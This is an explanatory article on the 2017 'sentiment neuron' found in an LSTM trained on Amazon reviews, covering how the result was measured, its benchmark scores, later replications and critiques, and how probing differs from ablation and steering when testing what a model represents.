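# Sentiment representations that emerge in language models trained to predict text

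## What does it mean for a language model to represent sentiment?

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every piece of text that could come next. Sentiment, also called polarity, is how positive or negative a text's attitude is, such as whether a review recommends or criticizes a product. Since 2017, researchers have repeatedly found quantities that track sentiment inside models trained only to predict text, without sentiment labels. How much these findings show depends on what "represent" means, since the word is used for both weak and strong claims. Distinguishing these claims requires some background on how the models learn and where they store information about earlier text.

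### Learning by prediction

A network starts with random weights, the adjustable numbers that determine how it turns input into output. A training program feeds it text from a large collection, split into characters, bytes (the units in which computers store text) or tokens (words or fragments of words). At each position, the network outputs a probability for every possible next piece, and the program adjusts the weights slightly to make the piece that actually followed more probable. The penalty for each prediction is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to that piece, which is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for one in a hundred. In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015) trained small networks on the characters of *War and Peace*. Their copy had 87 distinct characters, so each prediction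 was a list of 87 probabilities.

Researchers call this kind of training unsupervised because no person has to label each example. The text itself contains the correct answer at every position. It also contains sentiment, along with other things such as plots and prices, but the sentiment isn't labeled.

"Unsupervised" describes a model's training signal but doesn't indicate how much human judgement went into choosing the data. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) reported a single "sentiment neuron" in a network trained on Amazon product reviews, which they chose because they wanted a good representation of sentiment. They used labelled examples only after training, to fit a simple classifier to the network's internal numbers, as OpenAI's plain-language account of the experiment, *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), explains.

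### What a network carries through a text

Good prediction often depends on something many characters back, so a network needs a way to carry information forward. A recurrent network does this with one list of numbers, its hidden state, which it updates after every character. In the plainest version the update is

h_t = tanh(W[x_t, h_{t−1}])

Here x_t is a vector representing the new character and h_{t−1} is the state so far. The network stacks the two, multiplies them by a weight matrix W, and squashes each resulting number into the range from −1 to 1. It uses the same W at every step. A long short-term memory network, or LSTM, adds a second list of memory cells, with gates that control how much of each cell the network keeps, overwrites or passes on. Radford and his co-authors describe the state as an "online summary" of the text so far. The first sentence of a review can influence a prediction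 at the end only through that summary.

A network's activations are the numbers it computes while it reads, unlike its weights, which stay fixed once training ends. Each coordinate of the activations is called a unit, or neuron. Two years before the sentiment neuron, Karpathy and colleagues showed that a single unit could stand for something a person would recognise. They coloured passages of *War and Peace* and of the Linux source code according to the value of one memory cell at a time, and looked for patterns. One cell had a high value at the start of each line, which decayed with every character until the next line break. Another switched on inside quotation marks. Others tracked comments in the code or grew stronger as the indentation deepened.

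Such cells help with prediction. Line breaks in the novel came roughly every 70 characters, so a cell that counts characters helps predict the next one. A cell that tracks quotations helps predict closing quotation marks, which are likely only when a quotation is open. The quotation cell also stayed on through a passage of about 230 characters, although training passed the error signal back through only 100. The authors guessed that the cell had formed on short quotations and then generalized to longer ones.

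However, this evidence came from visual inspection. In their survey *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021) call this method subjective and point out that it misses groups of neurons that carry a concept jointly. Quotation marks are also an unusually easy case, because a character is either inside them or not, whereas there is often no definite answer to whether a half-finished sentence is favourable.

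Most current language models are transformers, which keep a separate vector for each token instead of a single running state. This vector is called the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds its result back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. At any depth, it is the token's starting vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. The vector has hundreds of numbers in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

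Two kinds of component write to the stream. Attention heads move information between tokens by reading from the streams of earlier tokens and writing to the stream of the current one. In "The screen is awful, so I", a head working at "I" can fetch information from "awful". The other components, multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), transform the vector at one token without reading from the streams of other tokens. A researcher looking for sentiment therefore has more places to search than in a recurrent network. They have to specify which token to examine and after which layer, and the answer may differ between places.

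### Units and directions

Suppose a network has only two units. Two positive texts produce the activations (3, 1) and (5, 1), and two negative texts produce (−3, 1) and (−5, 1). A direction is a vector of length one in this space. A text's score on a direction is the dot product of its activations with that vector, which is found by multiplying the matching coordinates and adding the results. On the direction (1, 0), the positive texts score 3 and 5 and the negative texts score −3 and −5, so (1, 0) is a sentiment direction. A new text at (2, 7) scores 2 × 1 + 7 × 0 = 2, which is on the positive side. Its second coordinate might reflect the topic, the length, or no property we have a name for, but it doesn't affect the score.

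In this example the sentiment direction is also the first unit, so reading that unit would be enough. Rotating all the points by 45 degrees moves the sentiment direction to roughly (0.71, 0.71) and the new text to about (−3.5, 6.4). The text's score is still 2, but its first unit is now −3.5, between the values for the two negative texts (about −2.8 and −4.2), so anyone who relied on that unit alone would classify the text as negative.

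Rotating a transformer's residual stream, along with all the weight matrices that read from it and write to it, leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, so the architecture doesn't favour the coordinate axes over other directions in that space. MLPs and LSTM cells do apply operations to each unit separately, which makes features somewhat more likely to line up with single units, though they may not. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained very small networks on input features they controlled, and found that when features occur rarely enough, the networks represent more features than they have dimensions. This is possible because, although a space of n dimensions has room for only n exactly perpendicular directions, the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. When networks do this, features interfere with each other somewhat, and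 some units respond to several unrelated things.

That result concerns toy networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, still classes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. It also describes the broader idea that concepts correspond to directions as a useful approximation in some settings, not a general law. Researchers therefore need to test for a sentiment direction in each model.

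### Decodable, used, stored in one place

The weakest claim is that sentiment can be decoded from the model's activations. This means that a simple classifier, called a probe, can tell positive texts from negative ones using only the activations. Researchers freeze the language model, run labelled texts through it, record the activations, train the probe on some of them and test it on the rest.

The labels mostly come from two collections of film reviews. *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank* (Socher, Perelygin and colleagues, 2013) introduced the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), which breaks 11,855 review sentences into 215,154 phrases. Three people rated each phrase on a scale from very negative to very positive. Many studies use a two-way version that leaves out the neutral sentences. Stanford's *Large Movie Review Dataset* (IMDB) contains whole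 reviews, with 25,000 for training and 25,000 for testing. The labelled reviews are all "highly polar", so high accuracy on IMDB shows that a probe can separate strongly positive reviews from strongly negative ones, but it is little evidence that the probe can distinguish degrees of sentiment.

A probe can predict sentiment accurately without showing that the model represents it. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the known reasons. A flexible probe may memorise its training examples, so some researchers also train it on randomly assigned labels and compare its accuracy on those with its accuracy on the real ones. Probes can also extract a fair amount from networks with random weights, so a probe's accuracy means little unless it is compared with the accuracy achieved on such a network. A probe may also rely on something correlated with the property of interest. For example, *Beyond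 Decodability* (2026) notes that a probe for grammatical category may actually be recognising individual words. Similarly, a sentiment probe could do rather well on film reviews by recognising words such as "masterpiece" and "unwatchable".

Even a perfect score does not identify a unique direction. In the two-unit example, (0.8, 0.6) also separates the four labelled texts without error, giving 3 and 4.6 for the positive pair and −1.8 and −3.4 for the negative pair. It gives the new text a score of 5.8, while (1, 0) gives it 2. Four examples cannot determine which direction is right, and a large dataset can leave the same ambiguity if its texts are too similar.

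A stronger claim is that the model uses the information, meaning that its predictions depend on it. Probing cannot establish this, because the probe is a separate program that plays no part in the model's predictions. The residual stream can hold a lot of information that the model does not use. *What do your logits know?* (2026) notes that probes recover much from it that the next-token predictions do not show. To test for use, researchers have to intervene by changing the activations while the model runs and checking whether the output changes.

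One such intervention is ablation, which removes something from the model to see what it can no longer do. To ablate a direction, researchers subtract from each activation its own score times that direction. In the example, ablating (1, 0) moves the activations of all four labelled texts to the same point, (0, 1), and the activation of the new text to (0, 7). Later layers can then no longer use the difference between positive and negative along that direction. Other interventions replace an activation with one from a different text (activation patching) or push activations along a direction while the model generates text (steering).

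*Amnesic Probing* (2020) applied the removal test to grammatical properties such as parts of speech. According to Belinkov, removing a property that a probe could read easily did not always do much harm to the model's predictions. By contrast, in an earlier experiment on subject-verb agreement, researchers used a probe to adjust the activations, and the model's agreement improved. The two results are compatible because models use some of what probes find but not all of it, so each case needs its own test.

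The removal test can wrongly suggest that a model uses a property or that it doesn't. Removal may damage the model in ways unrelated to the property, so the drop in performance should be larger than the drop from removing random directions. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) found that in two of three cases, removing random directions hurt the model more than removing the property with the original procedure. Two newer, more precise removal methods passed this check. Barez and colleagues stress that a model may still use the information even if nothing changes after a removal, because it may hold a second copy elsewhere.

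Copies matter even more for the claim that sentiment is stored in one place, as the phrase "sentiment neuron" suggests. Imagine a network in which two units always carry the same value, so that positive texts sit at (4, 4) and negative texts at (−4, −4). A probe on the first unit alone classifies every text correctly. If researchers ablate everything except that unit, the sentiment signal survives, which shows that the unit is sufficient. But the second unit also stores sentiment, so ablating only the first would lose no information. To show that sentiment is stored in a single unit, researchers therefore need to test that the signal survives when they remove everything else, and that nothing else can replace the unit when they remove it.

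Doing the second experiment thoroughly takes a lot of work, because the 2017 network's 4,096 units form more than eight million pairs and far too many larger groups to test. Sajjad and colleagues note that researchers use approximations, which can miss the groups that matter. In a transformer, "one place" also needs defining, since it could mean a single unit, direction, layer or token.

The place where sentiment is easiest to find in a language model is not necessarily the best place to change it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) compared where a standard tracing method locates a fact in a model with how well editing at each layer changes that fact. The tracing results explained at most 3.2% of the variation in editing success beyond what the choice of layer explained. The paper studied facts, and sentiment may behave differently.

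## What did the 2017 sentiment neuron experiment find?

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever wanted to know whether a network trained only to predict text could produce features good enough to rival classifiers trained on labelled examples. Earlier attempts had mostly fallen short. Skip-thought vectors, for example, came from a network that read a sentence from a book and predicted the sentences before and after it. Classifiers built on those vectors still performed worse than ones trained directly for the task. Radford and colleagues suspected that the networks were too small and that novels had little in common with the consumer reviews used to test the features, so they trained a large network on reviews.

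### The reviews and the network

The training text was Amazon product reviews written between May 1996 and July 2014. Without duplicates, it contained over 82 million reviews and more than 38 billion bytes. Reviews are written largely to express opinions, so we can't infer from the experiment what the same network would have learned from other text, such as an encyclopaedia.

The network read text one byte at a time, which in English is usually one letter, space or punctuation mark. "Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment" says it was unclear whether predicting single bytes would lead a network to represent anything as abstract as an opinion.

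They compared smaller candidate networks after a single pass through the data and settled on a multiplicative LSTM with one layer of 4,096 units. Krause, Murray and colleagues (2016), in *Multiplicative LSTM for sequence modelling*, had introduced this design to let each input change the network's state in its own way. A plain recurrent network adds a contribution from the new input to a contribution from the old state. The multiplicative version first multiplies the two together:

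m_t = (W_mx x_t) ⊙ (W_mh h_{t−1})

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying matching coordinates. The vector x_t identifies the current byte, so W_mx x_t is a list of 4,096 multipliers specific to that byte. In effect, the network has a different transition matrix for each possible byte. For example, reading "d" after "ba" can produce a very different state than reading "r" would.

The remaining equations are those of an ordinary LSTM, except that m_t takes the place of the previous state h_{t−1}:

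ĥ_t = W_hx x_t + W_hm m_t

i_t = σ(W_ix x_t + W_im m_t)

o_t = σ(W_ox x_t + W_om m_t)

f_t = σ(W_fx x_t + W_fm m_t)

c_t = f_t ⊙ c_{t−1} + i_t ⊙ tanh(ĥ_t)

h_t = tanh(c_t) ⊙ o_t

The function σ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1. The vectors i, f and o are gates on the memory cells c. Gate i controls how much is written to each cell, f controls how much the cell keeps, and o controls how much it passes on.

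The equation for c_t matters most for sentiment because it determines how long a unit can retain a value. If a unit's forget gate stays at 0.99, less than 1% of a value stored 500 bytes earlier remains. At 0.999, about 61% remains. A unit that tracks the tone of a whole paragraph needs either a forget gate very close to 1 or further evidence of that tone later in the text.

Krause and colleagues argued that byte-specific transitions help a network recover after a surprising input. They compared their multiplicative LSTM with a two-layer LSTM on the characters in Wikipedia text that were hardest for both networks to predict. The networks had similar losses on those characters, 6.27 and 6.29 bits. On the next character, however, the multiplicative LSTM had a loss of 2.26 bits and the two-layer LSTM 2.48, a gap twice as large as the overall difference between them. Radford and colleagues found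 that the multiplicative LSTM also learned faster than a standard one on the Amazon reviews.

This design has five large recurrent matrices, one more than an ordinary LSTM. With 4,096 units, the five matrices contain about 84 million weights, or roughly one per review.

OpenAI trained the network for a single pass through the data, in a million updates. Each update used 128 stretches of text, each 256 bytes long. The network kept its state from one stretch to the next, so it could in principle use information from much further back than 256 bytes. Training took about a month on four Nvidia graphics processors, and OpenAI reported a speed of 12,500 characters per second.

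The finished model reached 1.12 bits per byte, which is the prediction penalty described earlier, averaged over all bytes and calculated with base-2 logarithms. A network that gave all 256 possible bytes equal probability would score 8 bits per byte. The model gave the correct next byte a probability of about 46%, measured as a geometric mean.

### From a review to a classifier

"Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment" converted each text, whatever its length, into 4,096 numbers. It first replaced the text's line breaks with spaces, because a line break marked the end of a review in the training data. It then added a line break and a space at the front to signal the start of a new review. The model processed the text with all its states initially set to zero. The features were the values of its 4,096 memory cells after the last byte, with tanh applied to bring each value between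 −1 and 1.

The classifier was logistic regression, which estimates the probability that a text is positive as

p = σ(w · f + b)

Here f is the list of features, w holds one weight per feature, and b is an offset. Fitting the classifier means finding the w and b that minimize

−Σ log(probability given to the correct label) + λ Σ |w_j|

The first sum runs over the labelled texts and measures error. The second, called an L1 penalty, runs over the weights, and λ sets its strength. The more common L2 penalty adds up the squares of the weights instead.

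The choice of penalty affects how the classifier spreads its weights. Suppose one unit has the value 0.8 on positive texts and −0.8 on negative ones, ten other units have 0.08 and −0.08, and the classifier needs a total score of 4 on positive texts. The L2 penalty is smallest when the strong unit has a weight of about 4.5 and each weak unit has about 0.45. The L1 penalty is smallest when the strong unit has a weight of 5 and the others have exactly zero. L2 squares the weights, so small ones add little to the penalty and many of them remain. L1 grows in proportion to a weight's size, so the same weight adds the same penalty on any unit, but on a weak unit it adds only a tenth as much to the score.

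Radford and colleagues used L1 regularization because it worked better when they had very few labels. L1 is known to help when most features are irrelevant to the task, so they took this as a sign that few of the model's features mattered for sentiment. That is plausible for a model that has to track everything useful for predicting the next byte. When they checked which features the classifiers relied on, they found one unit that corresponded directly to sentiment.

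In a May 2017 blog post, Rakesh Chada repeated this step with the released weights of the trained model, fitting an L1 classifier to reviews of businesses from the website Yelp. Unit 2388 had by far the largest weight in the classifier, and a few other units had smaller but noticeable weights.

An L1 penalty pushes a classifier to put its weight on few units, so one dominant weight is weak evidence that the sentiment information is concentrated in one unit. A better test is how well that unit classifies reviews on its own.

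### The scores

Radford and colleagues ran that test on IMDB, the collection of strongly positive and strongly negative film reviews. The distribution of the unit's final values had two separate peaks, one for each kind of review. A single cut-off between them classified 92.30% of the 25,000 test reviews correctly. A classifier with access to all 4,096 units reached 92.88%, which means it classified 145 more reviews correctly.

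Radford and colleagues concluded that this one unit held almost all the sentiment information that the model retained. The scores show that the unit is nearly sufficient for this task, but other units could hold copies of the same information. In a later version of the paper, they added that a second model, trained almost identically, also had a unit that did this well, scoring 92.42% on IMDB.

The paper's record score came from a different test, the binary version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), with a classifier that could use all the units. It scored 91.8%, compared with 90.2% for the previous best, an ensemble of 30 models. Other systems have long since surpassed that score. On IMDB, the best system in 2017 already scored higher than both the single unit and the full set of features.

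| Test | Features used | Score | Best rival score cited in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST, positive or negative | all units | 91.8% | 90.2% |
| SST, five grades | all units | 52.9% | 53.6% |
| IMDB film reviews | one unit | 92.30% | 94.09% |
| IMDB film reviews | all units | 92.88% | 94.09% |
| Film review sentences (MR) | all units | 86.9% | 83.1% |
| Product review sentences (CR) | all units | 91.4% | 86.3% |
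| Subjective or objective (SUBJ) | all units | 94.6% | 95.5% |
| Opinion polarity (MPQA) | all units | 88.5% | 93.3% |
| Yelp reviews, positive or negative | all units | 95.22% | 95.64% |
| Paraphrase detection | all units | 75.0% | 77.4% |
| Semantic relatedness (SICK), correlation | all units | 0.792 | 0.868 |

The classifier also needed very few labels. Radford and colleagues trained it on small numbers of labelled sentences from SST and averaged the results over 100 runs. According to OpenAI, 11 labelled sentences were enough to match a convolutional network trained on all 6,920, and 232 were enough to match the 30-model ensemble. Radford and colleagues used only the sentence labels, but some of the rival systems also learned from SST's phrase labels, which bring the total to 76,961.

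The L1 penalty helps explain how 11 examples could pick out the right unit among 4,096. If all the other units were positive or negative at random, about four of them would sort 11 texts perfectly by chance. But the penalty favours units whose values differ widely between the two classes, because they need less weight to produce the same score. A unit with large values of one sign for praise and the opposite sign for complaints therefore has a large advantage over one that gets the signs right by chance.

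Chada also used unit 2388 without a fitted cut-off, calling a Yelp review positive if the unit's value was above zero and negative if it was below. This classified about 93.67% of the reviews correctly. Chada described this as working without any training, but identifying the unit and learning which end of its range meant praise had required labelled reviews. A classifier that Chada trained on the whole Yelp dataset reached about 94.86%, only 1.2 percentage points higher.

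### What the unit responds to

The unit has a value after every byte, so OpenAI could colour each character of a review by that value, much as Karpathy and colleagues had done for their quotation cell. The value changed sharply at words such as "best" and "horrendous" and at the ends of phrases and sentences. One reviewer complained that "about 99.8 percent of that got lost in the film". OpenAI noted that the value dropped after "lost" and dropped further at the end of the sentence, although "in the film" expresses no opinion. Counting positive and negative words wouldn't produce that second drop.

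Radford and colleagues described the unit as an "online estimate of the local sentiment". They picked their illustrations from 100 reviews with especially high contrast, while Chada's examples from Yelp included some less flattering ones. In one, the reviewer opened with sarcasm, made several plain complaints and then praised a different restaurant. The unit stayed positive through the sarcasm, turned negative during the complaints and became positive again during the praise, so it followed the local tone rather than the reviewer's opinion of the restaurant under review. In another example, the unit stayed positive throughout despite obvious criticism, and Chada couldn't explain why.

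### Where the features fell short

The model's advantage was largest on text that resembled its training data. It clearly beat earlier results on sentences from film and product reviews, but "Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment" acknowledges that the product reviews, which came from Amazon, almost certainly overlapped with the training text. The model did no better than earlier unsupervised methods on the other two tests of the same kind, SUBJ and MPQA. SUBJ involves classifying sentences as subjective or objective, and MPQA involves classifying short expressions of opinion as positive or negative.

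The MPQA result is the more informative of the two because MPQA also tests sentiment. The model scored 88.5%, nearly five points below the best rival and slightly below the better of two versions of skip-thought vectors, which were trained on books. What the model learned about sentiment in reviews therefore did not fully carry over to opinions expressed elsewhere. The model also fell short of the best earlier result on the five-grade version of SST, which the paper calls confusing given the model's record on the two-way version. A representation that separates good from bad cleanly could still be poor at telling "good" from "very good", but the paper doesn't test that explanation.

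The model did worst on semantic relatedness, a task that involves predicting how closely people think two sentences are related. The sentences came from descriptions of images and videos, such as "A sea turtle is hunting for fish". The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.792 with the human ratings, compared with 0.858 for skip-thought vectors. Radford and colleagues attributed this to the model's training on product reviews, which contain few sentences of that sort.

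The Yelp dataset has 598,000 reviews, far more than any of the others, so it tested the classifier with plenty of labels. Accuracy levelled off after about ten labelled examples, and increasing the number ten-thousandfold raised it by only a little over one percentage point. "Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment" calls this limit a "capacity ceiling". With the full dataset, the classifier reached 95.22%, slightly below the 95.64% of a linear classifier that used only the 500,000 most frequent word sequences, up to five words long.

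"Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment" offers several explanations for the model's weaker results on Yelp reviews. Yelp reviews are about businesses, so they discuss topics such as location and hospitality that rarely come up in product reviews. A linear classifier on fixed features can also learn only a limited amount from labeled examples, while a network trained for the task can keep improving as labels are added. Because the model reads byte by byte, its final state may mostly reflect the last few sentences of a long review.

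Chada's analysis gives some reason to doubt that length alone caused the errors. If it had, the reviews that the unit misclassified should have been longer than the ones it got right, but when Chada plotted the lengths of both groups, the distributions looked identical. Chada compared them only by eye, though, and tested one unit rather than the full classifier.

### Writing with the unit held fixed

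"Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment" tested whether the model uses the sentiment unit when it predicts text. The model generates text one byte at a time, drawing each byte from the probabilities it predicts given the text so far. In an early form of steering, the researchers overwrote the unit's value at every step, with +1 for positive text or −1 for negative text.

With the unit held at +1, one sample began "Best hammock ever! Stays in place and holds it's shape." In another, the product "does what it is supposed to". With the unit held at −1, the model generated a complaint about an empty package that included the words "A waste of time and money."

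The negative samples were less consistent. One began "Great little item" and followed with a complaint that it was hard to attach to a crib. Another began "great product but no seller" and later described the product as broken. A third included praise for the fit of a cover but ended "Very disappointed". Radford and colleagues noted that every negative sample contained some criticism, but several also contained praise. They suggested that the training data might be responsible, since it had more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews. Real complaints also often open with a concession, so some of the praise could be an accurate imitation of how people write negative reviews.

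The test shows that the unit influences what the model writes, but not how large the influence is. The paper includes five random samples for each setting, but no count of how often the text matched the intended tone and no samples with the unit left alone for comparison. Chada tried the same thing and mostly got the intended tone. When Chada held the unit at the positive end and started the text with "I can't", the model continued with "wait to try the other flavors". Some samples missed, including one that praised a "Great DVD" when the intended tone was negative.

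The settings were also more extreme than any value the unit can reach on its own. In the equations above, a unit's output is the product of two numbers that are each smaller than 1 in size, so it can approach +1 or −1 but never reach either. Holding it at one of these limits for a whole review pushes the model much harder than any real text would. The samples are therefore better evidence of what the unit can do than of how much the model relies on it when reading ordinary text.

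Radford and colleagues did not determine why such a unit had formed. They conjectured that sentiment helps predict the text of reviews and that an LSTM's gates may make the network more likely to store sentiment in a single unit.

### From the sentiment neuron to GPT

OpenAI introduced its first GPT model in June 2018, 14 months after announcing the sentiment neuron. At the GPT launch, OpenAI said it had developed the approach "following our sentiment neuron work", which had convinced its researchers that unsupervised training on enough text could produce useful features. They next wanted to see whether one model could serve many different tasks.

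The researchers still trained the new model to predict what comes next, but they used a transformer with 12 blocks instead of a recurrent network, and a few thousand books instead of Amazon reviews. After this first stage of training, they adjusted the model itself on labelled examples of each task (fine-tuning) instead of using it as a fixed source of features.

The first GPT was trained on books. The 2017 paper had called it "unrealistic" to expect such a model to preserve the exact sentiment of a review. After fine-tuning, GPT scored 91.3% on the two-way SST task, close to the 91.8% of the model trained on reviews. That score alone doesn't refute the earlier claim, because fine-tuning could have supplied much of what the books lacked. But OpenAI also tested the model without fine-tuning, by adding the word "very" after each sentence and checking whether the model gave "positive" or "negative"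 a higher probability of coming next. This gave the right answer about 80% of the time. The model had evidently learned a good deal about sentiment from books, even if it was less precise than the one trained on reviews.

People at OpenAI have since described the 2017 result as important to the company's history. In a conversation with Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, published as *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), Sutskever called the work "the precursor to GPT-1" and credited Radford with many of the advances. He recalled that when the transformer appeared, the team saw at once that it was what they needed. Greg Brockman, another OpenAI founder, said at a conference that year that the model trained on Amazon reviews had convinced the team that a language model could get beyond syntax to meaning, and that "we just knew we had to push and push", according to IoT World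 Today's *The Story Behind ChatGPT* (2023).

Both were speaking months after ChatGPT had made the company famous, when it was easy to see the earlier work as leading directly to GPT. The 2018 announcement is better evidence because OpenAI wrote it before anyone knew where GPT would lead. In it, OpenAI confirms the link but also credits two other methods. These were semi-supervised sequence learning, a method of training an LSTM on unlabelled text and then fine-tuning it to classify documents, and ULMFiT, which took the same approach with a single general-purpose language model.

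## Is the sentiment held in one neuron?

Radford and colleagues based their claim about the sentiment neuron mainly on the finding that it classified IMDB reviews almost as well as all 4,096 units together. They didn't test how well the other units do without it. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, ran both tests on four collections of reviews and concluded that a good classifier doesn't need the neuron.

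### Deleting the neuron

Donnelly and Roegiest studied the original network, using the weights OpenAI had released. They followed the 2017 method and trained classifiers on all the units, on every unit except the sentiment neuron, and on the sentiment neuron alone.

| Features | SST | MR | CR | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All units | 91.76% | 87.52% | 91.38% | 92.28% |
| Sentiment neuron deleted | 91.87% | 86.96% | 90.72% | 91.77% |
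| Sentiment neuron only | 88.52% | 84.52% | 88.33% | 91.46% |

Deleting the neuron never lowered accuracy by more than 0.7 points. Accuracy on SST rose slightly, which Donnelly and Roegiest took as a sign that the neuron can interfere with the classifier. But the rise amounts to about two test sentences, so it could easily be noise.

The bottom row suggests that IMDB was a favourable dataset for testing the 2017 claim. On IMDB, the neuron's accuracy is within a point of the full set's, but on the three collections of shorter texts it is about three points lower, which on SST means roughly 40% more errors. Saying that the neuron holds "almost all" the sentiment information is fair for IMDB but somewhat overstated for single sentences.

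Donnelly and Roegiest also trained a classifier on each unit by itself, and some other units performed about as well as the sentiment neuron. The sentiment neuron stands out clearly in plots of a classifier's weights, but an L1 penalty can produce such a spike even if other units are near-copies of it.

They then drew 100 units at random, trained a classifier on them, and repeated this 1,000 times. Most of these classifiers scored higher than the sentiment neuron, which fell in the lower tail of the distribution of their scores. A random draw of 100 units from 4,096 includes the sentiment neuron about 2.4% of the time, so roughly 975 of the 1,000 classifiers would not have included it.

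The comparison is uneven, though, because many weak signals can add up to a strong one. If 100 units each had the right sign on 60% of texts and their mistakes were independent, a majority vote would be right about 97% of the time. Real units make overlapping mistakes, so combining them helps less. The experiment shows that a lot of sentiment information exists outside the neuron, but the neuron may still hold far more of it than a typical unit.

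### How both results can be true

A little information theory makes it easier to see what each paper measured. Let S be a text's true label, U the final value of the sentiment neuron, and R the final values of the other 4,095 units. The mutual information I(S; U) is the amount by which knowing U reduces uncertainty about S. I(S; R | U) is the further reduction from R for someone who already knows U. The total information splits in two ways:

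I(S; U, R) = I(S; U) + I(S; R | U)

I(S; U, R) = I(S; R) + I(S; U | R)

Radford and colleagues found that adding the other units to the neuron helped little on IMDB, which suggests that the last term of the first line is small. Donnelly and Roegiest found that adding the neuron to the other units helped little, which suggests that the last term of the second line is small. Both terms can be small if U and R carry mostly the same information. In that case, either the neuron alone or the other units together are enough for good accuracy, so neither is necessary.

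Accuracy is only a rough stand-in for mutual information, but the same reasoning applies. Donnelly and Roegiest present their result as contrary to the 2017 paper. It contradicts the idea, encouraged by the name "sentiment neuron", that the network stores sentiment in only one neuron, but not the paper's IMDB scores, which they largely reproduced.

### Removing a feature from the classifier

Donnelly and Roegiest deleted the neuron only from the classifier's input, so the network still read each text with the neuron working normally. At every byte, the network's whole previous state feeds into every unit, so the other units could have received some of their sentiment information from the neuron. Deleting the neuron's final value would not remove that information.

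To find out whether the network needs the neuron, researchers would have to hold it at a neutral value while the network reads. They could then check whether the other neurons still separate praise from complaints and whether the network gets worse at predicting the next byte of a review. Neither paper reports this experiment. Radford and colleagues fixed the neuron at +1 or −1, which showed that it can influence the text the network generates but didn't test whether the network needs it.

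The effect of removing units also depends on whether researchers retrain the classifier afterward. Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018) tested this in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, using an LSTM language model and classifiers that identified the parts of speech of English words. With all the units, the classifier was right 92.9% of the time. When the researchers ranked the units by their importance to the classifier and set all but the bottom 10% to zero, its accuracy fell to 18.4%. A new classifier trained on the same bottom 10% reached 62.4%, so the units that were least important to the first classifier still contained a good deal of information about parts of speech.

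Donnelly and Roegiest retrained their classifiers after each deletion, so their test measures whether sentiment information is available elsewhere, not how much the original classifier relied on the neuron. If they had instead set the neuron to zero in a finished classifier that gave it a dominant weight, accuracy would probably have fallen much further.

### Adding a word at the end

Donnelly and Roegiest also objected to describing a text by the network's final state, because they suspected that the end of the text had too much influence on it. To test this, they added the word "Wonderful" to the end of every test example and left the labels unchanged. On SST, the accuracy of the classifier that used all the final values fell from 91.76% to 52.17%. About half of the SST sentences are positive, so a classifier that labeled every sentence positive would score about the same. Adding "Terrible"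 instead reduced accuracy to 72.16%.

They then replaced each unit's final value with its average over the whole text. With these averages, accuracy on SST was nearly the same after adding "Wonderful" (89.13%) as after adding "Terrible" (89.02%). But on unaltered SST sentences, the averages scored 88.03%, nearly four points below the final values.

Longer texts were harder to disrupt. On IMDB, where the reviews are about ten times as long, adding one "Wonderful" lowered the accuracy of the final-state features only to 91.16%. Adding ten lowered it to 50.30%, while the accuracy of the averaged features was still 89.73%. On unaltered IMDB reviews, the averages did slightly better than the final values, and a classifier using both did best, at 93.86%.

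These results fit the earlier description of the neuron as a running estimate of local sentiment. If a complaint ends with "Wonderful", the local sentiment at the last byte is positive, so the estimate should be positive too. It is a mistake to treat that last reading as the sentiment of the whole text. The final-state classifier in this test had access to all 4,096 units, and the last word still skewed its output.

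More units had large weights in the sentiment classifier when it used features averaged over time instead of final values. How much a single neuron stands out therefore depends partly on how researchers summarise the network's activity.

Neither method handled indirect opinions well. The two shared between 30% and 40% of their errors. One example was a review that compared a film to a blend of Orwell, Kafka, George Lucas and others but used no plainly positive or negative words.

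### The neuron in other networks

The sentiment neuron has turned up repeatedly, which suggests it was not an accident of one training run. The second model that Radford and colleagues trained also had one, so they called the sentiment unit an example of a "convergent representation", meaning one that develops independently in separate training runs.

Engineers at Nvidia reproduced the experiment and published their code as *sentiment discovery*. On SST, a classifier with access to all their network's units gave a nonzero weight to 107 of them and scored 91.27%, while one limited to the best unit scored 86.71%. This 4.6-point gap is wider than the 3.2 points that Donnelly and Roegiest measured in OpenAI's network.

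The best unit in Nvidia's network was number 1285, rather than 2388 as in OpenAI's, and its activation was high for negative text and low for positive text. Donnelly and Roegiest trained their own network and also found a strongly predictive unit with the opposite sign to OpenAI's. According to Nvidia's documentation, some training runs produce a positive sentiment neuron and others a negative one.

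The LSTM equations explain this. If we flip the sign of the weights that produce a unit's candidate value ĥ, the unit's cell value and output also change sign, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). If we also flip the sign of the weights that the rest of the network applies to that output, every other number in the network stays the same. The two versions make identical predictions, although a high value means praise in one and complaint in the other. Training favors neither version, so which one appears depends on the random starting weights. A unit's index is also arbitrary, because swapping two units along with all their weights leaves the predictions unchanged.

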